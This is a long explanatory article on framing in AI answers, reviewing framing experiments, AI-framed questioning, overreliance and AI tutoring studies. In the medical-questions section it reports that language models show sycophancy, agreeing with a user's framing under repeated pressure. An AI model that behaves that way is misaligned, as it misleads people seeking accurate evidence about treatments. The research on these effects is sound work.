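# How AI systems frame questions and answers: aids to understanding, and the line to manipulation

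## What framing is, and how its effects are measured

People now ask AI systems questions they once took to a friend, a search engine or a professional, such as whether a treatment works or an argument holds up. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. Every answer they give has a form as well as a content. The system puts something first, includes some facts and leaves out others, gives a chance as a success rate or a failure rate, and phrases a point as a statement or a question. The frame is this choice of wording, order, emphasis and form.

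Every answer has a frame, whether it comes from an AI system, a doctor explaining an operation or a newspaper reporting a strike. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers had studied the effects of framing for decades before chatbots existed. A frame can help someone notice a gap in an argument or give up a misconception. It can also lead them to a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Steering, used here as a neutral term, means moving a person toward a particular conclusion, whether by good reasons or by other means. Manipulation is steering that wrongs the person steered, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong.

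### The same fact in different words

In the best-known framing experiment, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read about the programs' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of lives lost.

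| Wording | Sure option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved"; otherwise nobody | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | "400 people will die" | 22% | "1/3 probability that nobody will die"; otherwise all 600 do | 78% |

The sure option is the same program in both versions, and so is the gamble. All four options have the same expected result, 200 people alive and 400 dead. Yet support for the sure program fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university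 faculty and physicians.

Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. That point is 600 deaths when the programs are described by lives saved, and no deaths when they are described by lives lost. Each additional life saved or lost changes the value a little less than the one before. If v is the value a person places on an outcome, saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, or v(200) > ⅓ v(600), which makes the sure program attractive. Similarly, 400 deaths are more than two-thirds as bad as 600, or v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600), so the gamble looks better when the outcomes are described as deaths. People also tend to treat moderate and high probabilities as smaller than they are, which strengthens both preferences.

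Equivalence framing means presenting the same fact in different words. It gives researchers an unusually clear benchmark, which Tversky and Kahneman called invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Under invariance, different descriptions of one choice should produce the same preference, so if people choose differently when the facts are the same, the wording caused the change. Researchers disagree about how often two wordings really tell a listener the same thing. For example, "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200.

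### Different facts from the same story

Most framing outside the laboratory involves choosing which of several true facts to mention or stress, which is called emphasis framing. Its standard definition comes from communication research. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting certain parts of a subject and making them more salient than the rest, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves praise or blame, and what to do about it, though a text need not do all of these. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, which picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels and endorsed support for the other side.

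Entman put as much weight on what a frame leaves out as on what it includes, because readers can hardly weigh an explanation they never see. He also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, since salience also depends on the reader. A person with strong views on civil liberties might reject mandatory AIDS testing even if a pollster mentioned only public health. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguished frames in communication, which are in the words, from frames in thought, which are in a person's mind. A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication shapes a frame in thought.

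Emphasis framing has no invariance benchmark, meaning no standard that opinions should stay the same across frames. Druckman cites survey work in which people tended to support government spending on the poor when the question linked it to poor people's chance of getting ahead, and tended to oppose it when the question linked it to higher taxes. Both considerations are relevant, so someone who changes their mind on hearing about the taxes may be reasoning well. Druckman interpreted the evidence as showing that citizens mostly use frames competently, with some isolated exceptions. Since a shift in opinion that would count as an error under equivalence framing may not be one under emphasis framing, researchers studying AI answers have to specify which kind they are testing.

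### Three ways into a conversation

Suppose a person with lung cancer asks a chatbot for help choosing between surgery and radiation therapy. Framing can enter this exchange at three places, starting with the user's own question.

"How effective is surgery for lung cancer?" and "How ineffective is surgery for lung cancer?" call for the same evidence. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether language models treat such pairs alike. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments, one positive and one negative, and gave eight models the same trial abstracts for both questions in a pair. Another model then judged what each answer concluded from the evidence. Answers to the opposite wordings agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the identical positive question. The change in wording therefore added about four points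 of disagreement to the 24 or so that occurred without it. In four-turn conversations where the simulated user kept pressing one view, the gap grew to nearly eight points (70.7% against 78.4%). Yun and colleagues connect this growth with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want.

Some of their pairs differ in more than wording. A request for studies showing that a treatment is good calls for different evidence than a request for studies showing that it is harmful, so different answers need not be a fault. However, the gap was largest for the plain "how effective" and "how ineffective" pair. No human readers took part, so the experiment could not show what patients would have done with the answers. It does indicate that a user's framing can carry over into the reply.

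A chatbot may also frame a decision by asking the user a question. "Which worries you more, the operation itself or the cancer returning?" is a reasonable thing to ask a patient, but it brings those two considerations to mind first. In old survey work that Druckman recounts, 36% of Americans agreed that communist reporters from abroad should be free to work in the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, because that question made people think about fairness between the two sides. A chatbot can go further and, instead of giving the reason for its verdict, ask a question that leaves the user to work it out, a technique known as AI-framed questioning.

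Long before chatbots, researchers used the lung cancer patient's choice to test the framing of the answer itself. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read that, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation therapy the numbers were 100, 77 and 22. Others saw the same statistics as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and none, 23 and 78 for radiation.

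Of the participants shown the survival figures, 18% chose radiation therapy, compared with 44% of those shown the mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman, who describe the experiment, suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of immediate survival from 90% to 100%. Physicians were as susceptible to the framing as the patients.

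The same figures allow emphasis framing without any rewording. Giving only the five-year numbers, 34 alive after surgery against 22 after radiation, favors surgery, while stopping after the first year, with 68 against 77, favors radiation. Both answers would be true. The shorter answer is not necessarily worse, since a patient who wants above all to be at a wedding next spring has good reason to care about the first year. A system that knew this and put the one-year figure first would be helping. But a patient who had said nothing about a wedding could receive the same reply, so its text alone would not show whether the emphasis suited the patient's priorities.

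### What studies count as an effect

Researchers can measure several different outcomes when they test an explanation or an answer, but summaries of their work often fail to distinguish them. The table shows how each outcome might look for the lung cancer patient.

| Outcome | What researchers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | The person's own rating of how well they understand | The patient gives "I understand this recommendation" four out of five |
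| Tested comprehension | Answers to questions about the content | The patient can say how many of 100 surgery patients are alive after five years |
| Discernment | Telling true from false claims, or valid from invalid arguments, against a known answer | The patient rejects the claim that radiation has the better five-year survival |
| Agreement with the AI | How often the person's choice matches the AI's | The patient picks the treatment the chatbot suggested |
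| Overreliance | Following the AI's advice when it is wrong | The chatbot swaps two figures, and the patient follows its conclusion |
| Unassisted accuracy | How well the person judges new cases without the AI | The patient reads the figures for another treatment correctly, alone |

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. A person can therefore be good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones and still believe false things about lung cancer.

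Felt understanding is the easiest of these to measure, but it is also easy to mistake for actual understanding. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), science readers favoured a language model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The feedback also suggested that replacing a term such as "NP-hard" with a generic paraphrase can make a text easier to read but less precise. A reader may be more comfortable with the new version and know less about what the original said. Formulas that score the text itself don't solve this problem. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared eight automatic readability measures with human judgments of plain-language summaries. Six of them, including the widely used Flesch–Kincaid grade level, correlated with those judgments at less than 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The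 human judgments also covered only how readable the summaries were, and did not test comprehension.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment, run before the present chatbots, that showed how far ratings can differ from decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, designed to make mistakes, recommended an answer. Of the 102 participants in the analysis, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 also saw explanations. The explanation was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised for half the plates, and four pictures of plates it had classed as similar for the other half.

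When participants compared the two kinds of explanation, 65% trusted the AI more with ingredient lists than with pictures, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it overall. The two kinds worked about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants still reached the correct answer 63% of the time with the pictures but only 48% of the time with the lists. Ratings of understanding did not differ between the two. A designer who went by what users said would therefore have chosen the lists, even though they left users more exposed to the AI's errors.

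In a companion experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 other people to predict what the AI would decide, a common shortcut in research on explanations. This time the preference reversed, and 62% preferred the AI with the pictures. Preferences seem to depend on the task, which is another reason to treat ratings with caution.

The ratings still have some value. Adding explanations of either kind raised trust, felt understanding and accuracy together, with correct answers going from 68% to 74%. But the ratings did not identify the better of two explanations. The setting was also narrow. The group without the AI answered only 46% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check a bad recommendation against. Nobody who had used the AI later judged new plates without it, so the experiment did not test whether the explanations taught them anything.

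The food experiment also shows how measuring only agreement can mislead. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who gets the answer wrong when the AI is wrong has agreed with it. If the AI was right on 18 of the 24 plates, as it was in the companion experiment, the reported averages imply that participants agreed with it about 74% of the time with the lists and 68% with the pictures, but that their accuracy was roughly the same, at 73% and 74%. The lists produced more agreement, but the part of that difference that matters comes from plates on which participants should have disagreed with the AI.

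The lung cancer choice has no right answer to check against. A chatbot that favoured radiation therapy could probably get more patients to agree by reporting deaths instead of survivors, without adding any facts. Some of those patients might have understood for the first time that surgery can kill within weeks, and decided that this mattered most to them. Others might have reacted to the word "die" and would change their minds again if they saw the survival figures. Both groups would be counted as agreeing, so to tell them apart a researcher has to find out whether they can state the figures and whether they would make the same choice under the other wording. Where a right answer exists, the researcher also has to test whether people reject the system's advice when it is wrong. As Druckman points out about political elites, identifying manipulation means working out what people would have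 preferred under other circumstances, and those circumstances are often hard to define.

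## Turning an explanation into a question

Whether an argument is valid has a definite answer, unlike which treatment a lung cancer patient should choose. Researchers can therefore use arguments to test whether people spot a flaw more reliably when an AI system tells them about it or asks them about it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) argued for asking in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. Their technique, AI-framed questioning, leaves the user to judge whether the argument is valid.

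### From a flaw to a question

Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!*, a short summary of the work for business readers, includes one argument from their experiment. Its claim is that violent video games cause aggression, and the reason given is that one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike, a shooting game.

To question this argument, a system first has to separate the claim (games cause aggression) from the reason (the stabbing). It then classifies the argument as valid or invalid by checking whether the claim could be false even if the reason is true. This argument is invalid because the stabbing could have happened as described even if games affected no other player.

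Next, the system looks for the gap, the missing assumption that would connect the reason to the claim. Here, it is that one player's behavior shows how games affect players in general, a mistake known as hasty generalization. Suppose P(x) means that x plays violent games, A(x) means that x is aggressive, and a is the player with the knife. The reason establishes only P(a) and A(a), which do not imply ∀x (P(x) → A(x)), the statement that everyone who plays violent games is aggressive. Finally, the system turns the gap into a question for the user and withholds its own verdict.

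The table shows the argument in the three forms the experiment compared. The question paraphrases the one in Business Digest, and the stated explanation is an example of its type.

| Form | What the person reads besides the argument | What the person still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing | Whether there is a flaw, and where |
| Stated explanation | This argument is invalid, because one aggressive player does not show that games make players aggressive | Whether to believe the AI |
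| Question | One player was aggressive after a violent game. Does this mean that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive? | Whether the reason supports the claim |

The question restates the argument in a stronger form. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it, so "games cause aggression" need not mean that anyone who plays will be aggressive. A reader could answer no and still reasonably think that games make some players more aggressive. The stabbing is poor evidence even for that weaker claim, because the player might have been just as violent without the game. A question about what he would have done without it would be fairer to the argument, though harder to answer.

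Answering no means only that the argument fails. Its conclusion could still be true, so it would be a mistake to infer that games are harmless.

### The 2023 experiment

Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge the logical validity of statements on socially divisive topics. They compared judgments made with no feedback, with stated explanations and with questions. The AI behind the feedback was always correct. Participants were significantly better at recognizing logically flawed statements with the questions than with either the explanations or no feedback.

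Business Digest reports that 70% of participants spotted the flaw in the video-game argument when the AI asked about it, compared with 50% for whom "the response was logically correct". The 50% figure could refer to people who read an explanation or to people who read only the argument, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

It is surprising that questions did better than explanations, because the AI never made a mistake and anyone who copied its stated verdicts would have had a perfect score. Participants who read explanations must have overruled some correct verdicts or failed to take them in.

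*AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the MIT Media Lab's project page, reports that the questions also increased people's desire to check information against additional sources before making up their minds. Looking up the stabbing would not have helped with the experiment's task, because the argument fails even if the report is accurate. But outside an experiment, people usually want to know whether games make players aggressive, and then reading further is the right thing to do.

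A better score on flawed arguments does not by itself mean better discernment, because someone who calls every argument invalid will catch all the flawed ones and get all the valid ones wrong. Suppose a person judges 20 arguments, half of them flawed. Alone, she rejects five of the flawed arguments and accepts eight of the valid ones, for 13 correct answers. With the AI's questions, she rejects seven of the flawed ones.

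| | Flawed arguments rejected | Valid arguments rejected | Difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 30 points | 13 of 20 |
| With questions, if she discerns better | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 50 points | 15 of 20 |
| With questions, if she is only more suspicious | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 points | 13 of 20 |

Her score on flawed arguments improves by the same amount in both of the bottom rows, so only her score on valid arguments can show whether the questions helped her reason or made her harder to convince of anything. Questions seem especially likely to make people harder to convince, because "does it follow that…?" sounds like a challenge even when the answer is yes. Danry and colleagues emphasize the improvement on flawed statements, which is evidence that questions help people catch bad arguments. Showing that questions improve reasoning in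 general would require equally good results on sound arguments.

### Why asking might help

MIT Media Lab describes the questions as "AI-supported self-explanations". Self-explanation means explaining material to oneself instead of only reading it. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a passage about the human circulatory system as they read. They learned more than ten other students who read the passage twice without explaining it. By the same logic, people who work out for themselves why one stabbing proves so little should understand the flaw better than people who read about it.

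The comparison is limited because those students talked through an entire text. A yes-or-no question requires much less, and a participant could answer the one about video games without explaining anything.

Another possible mechanism is cognitive forcing, the use of interface steps that make people think before they see advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. Among 199 participants, these steps reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

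AI-framed questioning resembles these designs, but it withholds the verdict altogether, whereas cognitive forcing only delays it. Users therefore can't skip ahead to the answer, but they can still ignore the question unless the interface requires a response.

There is also a simpler explanation for the result. "Does this mean that anyone who plays…?" invites the answer no, so the question may have conveyed the AI's verdict more politely. Politeness could matter a good deal on divisive topics. A person who has worried about video games for years may take the word "invalid" as an attack on their opinion, and a question gives them less to object to. The AI would still be steering them, even though the question leads to the right answer.

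The experiment's three conditions cannot show which of these accounts is correct. The stated explanation included a verdict and the question did not, so dropping the verdict alone might have produced the gain. A version in which the AI stated the gap without a verdict ("this is one player's behavior") would help separate the effect of dropping the verdict from the effect of asking a question. Researchers could also ask people to write why an argument fails. If those who saw questions gave better reasons than those who saw explanations, self-explanation would be a more convincing account than politeness.

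### When the AI is wrong

Much of the interest in questions comes from the hope that they will stop people from relying too much on AI. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for designers, recommends placing questions alongside the output of generative AI and suggests that they can reduce overreliance. The 2023 experiment could not test this, because its AI never gave wrong advice. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users.

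Real systems will misclassify some arguments. If an AI wrongly judges a valid argument to be invalid, an explanation gives the user a false verdict and a reason for it. A question at least lets the user answer that the argument holds. But they may assume the AI would not have asked unless something was wrong, and abandon a valid argument. If the AI overlooks a flaw, a question about a harmless part of the argument may draw attention away from it. People may also find a badly aimed question harder to recognize as a mistake than a false verdict, because it only looks unhelpful even after the truth comes out.

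A fair test would therefore include an AI that makes mistakes on both valid and invalid arguments, and would record how often people follow it in each case. In his master's thesis, *AI Enhanced Reasoning*, Danry (2023) examined the benefits of questions and people's susceptibility to deceptive AI explanations, and warned about overreliance on tools meant to support reasoning.

The experiment was also brief. A four-week study of AI conversations, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), found no lasting improvement in people's skills.

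### When the facts are in doubt

Microsoft's page shows another item from the experiment, an argument that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain ended up repealing its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. Like the video game argument, this one generalizes from a single case, and the question draws attention to that step.

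However, the reason is false. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which is still law in Great Britain. A participant could answer the AI's question correctly and still believe that Parliament had repealed the act. That would not count as an error in the experiment, which tested only judgments of validity. But if someone read the same argument online, failing to point out the false reason would be a serious omission. A system meant to help that reader would have to check whether the reason is true as well as whether it supports the claim.

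More recently, *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested questions as a form of advice on factual claims. The study gave 98 people 40 claims to judge as true or false, and asked how confident they were in each answer. They could then request advice, which they did in 77% of cases, and revise their answer. The advice came in eight styles. One gave the relevant evidence directly, one led the reader through a step-by-step deduction, and one, which the researchers called Socratic questioning, asked about missing evidence.

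Accuracy improved most with the direct answers and the step-by-step explanations, and less with Socratic questioning. The step-by-step explanations also encouraged deeper reflection, so asking questions is not the only way to make people think. Participants liked another style best, which pointed them to plausible context only loosely related to the claim.

One reason the result differs from the 2023 one may be that questions help only people who already have the information they need to answer them. One example in the paper is the claim that the television series *How I Met Your Mother* takes place in Los Angeles. If an AI asked about the setting, someone who had watched the series could recall its New York bars and apartments, but someone who had never seen it would have nothing to recall. With the argument about video games, everything a person needs to judge its validity is on the screen.

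Sabouri and colleagues call their study an exploratory probe, and it is not a direct replication of the earlier experiment. Each style of advice had its own five claims, so a style might have done well because its claims were easier to correct. The direct answers also contained the key evidence, which gave them an advantage in content as well as form.

The procedure may also have reduced the advantage of questions. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice and then had to ask for the advice, and both are cognitive forcing steps. If questions work by making people think first, they had less to add here, because even the participants who received direct answers had already done some thinking.

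Suspicion also complicates the results, because 26 of the 40 claims were false and someone who answered "false" every time would have been right 65% of the time. Even the deliberately misleading or absurd styles were followed by modest gains in accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that bad advice made people scrutinize the claims more closely, but it could also have made them more inclined to say "false". And unlike most people who consult a chatbot, participants learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they could discover that an adviser was unreliable and stop listening to it.

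### Questions in reading and writing tools

By 2025, questioning had become part of a wider effort to build AI systems that give people feedback on their reasoning. *Human-AI Interaction for Augmented Reasoning* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop held that year, which covered counterarguments, fact-checking and help with spotting flawed arguments. Such tools have to handle messier material than a claim and a single reason.

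In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) describe a browser extension they built for people reading online discussions. It uses a language model to find fallacies in comments and highlights them on the page. Hovering over a highlight shows why the passage is fallacious. From there, users can open suggested web searches with short summaries of the results, or a set of questions that challenge the comment. They can write replies to these questions and vote on them.

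The extension therefore tells users about a flaw before it asks them anything. Lim and colleagues wanted the AI to avoid judging whether comments were true, and to help users reach their own conclusions. But highlighting a passage as fallacious still judges its reasoning, though not its facts. If questions were effective in the 2023 experiment because they came without a verdict, the extension gives up that advantage.

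Before building it, the researchers ran a study with 12 university students that used no AI. Each student read seven Reddit comments on a contested topic, such as whether employers treat former convicts unfairly. They then read five slides about judging arguments and the misuse of persuasion, and went through the comments again. Only three changed their position on the topic, each by one point on a seven-point scale. A person can see that a comment is badly argued and still agree with it for other reasons, so this result doesn't mean the slides failed. Counting changes of opinion is a poor way to find out whether people have become more critical readers.

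Eighteen people then tried the extension on an online forum and gave interviews. They became more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them. Some found that the questions broadened their perspective or that the suggested searches matched what they had in mind. Others disliked the tool because it did not suit their reasons for visiting a forum or the way they preferred to think.

The participants also came across mistakes. Lim and colleagues had found that the language model detected fallacies with 84% accuracy on average, and they included this figure in the description that users saw. The share of the model's flags that are wrong also depends on how common fallacies are. Suppose the model is right 84% of the time on flawed and sound comments alike, and 20 of 100 comments are flawed. It will flag about 17 of those 20, but also about 13 of the 80 sound comments, so more than four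 in ten of its flags will be wrong.

Readers might also assume that the tool had checked and approved every comment it didn't flag, which in the same example would include about three flawed comments and 67 sound ones. Lim and colleagues list this "implied truth effect", along with information overload and overreliance, as ways the extension could backfire. An evaluation should also test for cynicism. A more cynical reader is better protected against flawed comments but more likely to dismiss sound ones, so the evaluation has to include plenty of both.

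Questions can also help people examine their own arguments. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) proposes a platform for group discussion in which several AI agents respond to a draft before its writer posts it. In the paper's classroom example, a teacher asks whether collaborative documents work better than having people edit one after another. A student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns.

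An agent called the Socratic Guide responds by asking what makes the documents confusing, whether the trouble comes from collaboration or from the complexity of spreadsheets, and whether features such as change tracking might fix it "rather than avoiding collaboration altogether". The student cannot reply to the agent as they would in a chat. They can revise the draft or ignore the questions, and post when they are satisfied. Bhatia and colleagues intend this as a pause for reflection.

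The question about spreadsheets is the closest of the three to AI-framed questioning. It points to a real gap, since a huge spreadsheet could confuse someone working alone, and it leaves the student to decide what to do about it. The question about change tracking is less neutral. It introduces a counterargument, and its wording suggests that the student wants to avoid collaboration, which isn't in the draft.

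Another agent, the Reflector, maps the student's claims and reasons, and here too the restatement is stronger than the original. The student wrote that collaborative documents "can be" confusing, but the map records the claim that collaborative editing is confusing. A student who didn't notice the change might spend the rest of the lesson defending a position they never held. Bhatia and colleagues have so far presented a design, which they plan to test for learning gains and robustness to bias. One useful test would be to ask students whether the map and the assumptions in the questions match what they meant.

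## Whether people judge better once the AI is taken away

In the 2023 experiment on flawed arguments, people made their judgments while the AI was helping them. Someone who spots the hasty generalization in the video-game argument with the AI's help might miss the same mistake in the next argument she reads alone. If self-explanation helps, guiding questions should prepare her better than ready answers. To test this, researchers have to take the AI away and give people new cases to judge.

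### Four weeks of news headlines

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested how people judged news on their own after discussing other news items with a chatbot. In the study, 67 people in the United States and Britain each completed three sessions, two weeks apart, judging whether headlines with pictures were real news or AI fabrications. In every session they first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

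The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web for the headline. Rani and colleagues instructed it to persuade the user of the correct answer, adapting the instructions from an experiment by Costello and colleagues. In that experiment, people described why they believed a conspiracy theory, and an AI replied with counterarguments fitted to their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth, and the drop lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence. Those conversations changed people's minds about the theory they discussed, and Rani and colleagues wanted to know whether similar conversations would also help people judge stories they had never discussed with the chatbot.

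| Stage | What participants judged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | Four items, alone | Down 6.8 points from week 0 to week 4, not statistically significant |
| With the AI | The same four items, after the conversations | Up 21.3 points on average compared with before the AI |
| After the AI | New items, alone | Down 15.3 points from week 0 to week 4 |

The chatbot was very persuasive. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. However, the study could not measure overreliance, because the researchers had dropped six of their 55 news items after the chatbot misclassified them.

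The fall in the last row came almost entirely from fabricated items, on which accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real news barely changed. Participants therefore seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake, at least in the minutes after they talked to the chatbot. If they had only become more trusting, they should also have accepted more of the real stories.

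Two conversations in the paper suggest why the chatbot's help did not carry over to new items. In one, a participant saw a fabricated item about the World Economic Forum in Davos and called it fake with 60% confidence. They then asked who runs the forum, how rich its founder is and what good it has done. The chatbot answered most of these questions, and the participant's confidence rose to 75%, but the exchange never covered how to recognize an AI-generated picture. In the other, a participant doubted a real photograph of voters in Kyrgyzstan because it showed soldiers. The chatbot explained that troops often guard polling stations in unstable countries, which might help the participant judge another election photograph but probably not a fabricated picture of a protest.

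The scores at the start of each session measure lasting skill better, because two weeks had passed since the previous conversation. They did not improve over the four weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the data are compatible with a serious loss of skill or with almost none. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall right after the conversations came partly from fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI.

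It is hard to say whether the AI caused either fall, because the study had no comparison group that judged the same kind of news for four weeks without a chatbot. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Participants might have become bored, or the fakes in the last session might have been harder to spot. The study gives good reason to doubt that persuasive conversations teach people to detect fake news, but it is much weaker evidence that such conversations damage their existing ability.

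Some participants felt they had learned a lot anyway. Eighteen of the 67 moved from skepticism about the chatbot to confidence in it. One complained in the first session that the AI cited no sources, but said in the last that they had learned from it to check a story against several credible sources. That advice is sound, but it may not have helped on the test because, according to the chatbot's instructions, users could not look anything up. A person who had learned to check sources might do better online than in the experiment.

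### Questions within the conversations

The chatbot used different strategies to persuade users. Sometimes it gave the answer at once, and sometimes it asked guiding questions, such as which details the user could verify. Rani and colleagues had a language model label the conversations for 21 such strategies, then calculated the correlation (r) between each strategy and accuracy on fake items.

Participants whose conversations included guiding questions tended to be more accurate before the AI's help (r = 0.46), slightly less accurate with it (r = −0.18), and more accurate on new items afterwards (r = 0.29). Those whose conversations started with the answer tended to be less accurate before the AI's help (r = −0.31). Rani and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that questions slow people down during the conversation but help them learn. This is plausible and fits the idea behind self-explanation,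 but the correlations cannot show that the questions caused any learning.

The main problem is that nobody was assigned to a chatbot that only asked questions. Every participant talked to the same system, which was given the user's initial rating of the news item and instructed to persuade the user of the truth. It had reason to present facts straight away to a user who had wrongly accepted a fake, and more room to ask questions of one who had already spotted it. Participants' good judgment could therefore have led to the questions, especially since they made each session's "before" judgments ahead of its conversations.

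The sample is also small. The reported percentages and counts imply that each correlation rests on 48 observations, 40 of which included guiding questions, so the comparison depends heavily on the other eight. With 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, the researchers could have calculated up to 63 correlations, and about three would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy only just passed it (p = 0.047). The correlation with earlier accuracy is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it is also the one that good judgment could most easily explain.

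Asking users how confident they were was associated with considerably lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42). Like the result for guiding questions, this is a correlation, so neither result proves that the questions affected accuracy. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions, a chatbot that gives answers or no chatbot, and then compare their judgments of new stories.

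### Hints and answers in mathematics

Education researchers have come closer to such a test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment with high-school students in Turkey. One group practiced mathematics with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI. The practice results shown here come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

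| Version | Practice, compared with students without AI | Exam, compared with students without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The hints prevented most of the harm but produced no gain. Students with the AI did more than twice as well in practice as classmates who never had it, but once it was taken away, the two groups did about the same. A teacher who judged the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much it was teaching.

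According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the tutor version also included input from teachers, so its advantage may come partly from better content and not only from withholding the answer. A hint also need not be a question; "Find a common denominator," for example, tells the student exactly what to do next.

Much shorter use of AI can also affect what people do alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used it solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for people who had worked without AI throughout.

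That gap was probably inflated. Liu and colleagues had excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weaker participants could stay in the sample by copying from the AI. When they repeated the experiment with 585 people and used an unaided pretest to exclude participants instead, the scores were 71% and 77%.

In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group without AI. As in the Turkish experiment, hints seem to have avoided the harm without adding any skill. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the 37 who reported ignoring it solved 89%. Since the group without AI also worked unaided, the people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same could be true,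 to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments that avoid this problem by randomly assigning learners to different ways of using AI. It reports the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would lift an average student above about 58% of the comparison group.

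| What the guided group had | Score without AI, compared with unguided AI users |
|---|---|
| An AI that gave hints instead of answers (mathematics, the Turkish experiment) | 0.18 SD higher |
| An AI tutor with built-in support instead of ChatGPT (programming) | No clear difference |
| A structured sequence of prompts to follow (construction engineering) | 0.78 SD higher |
| Written guidance on using the AI (two experiments) | 0.22 SD higher in one, no gain in the other |
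| A requirement to take notes (reading comprehension) | 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher |

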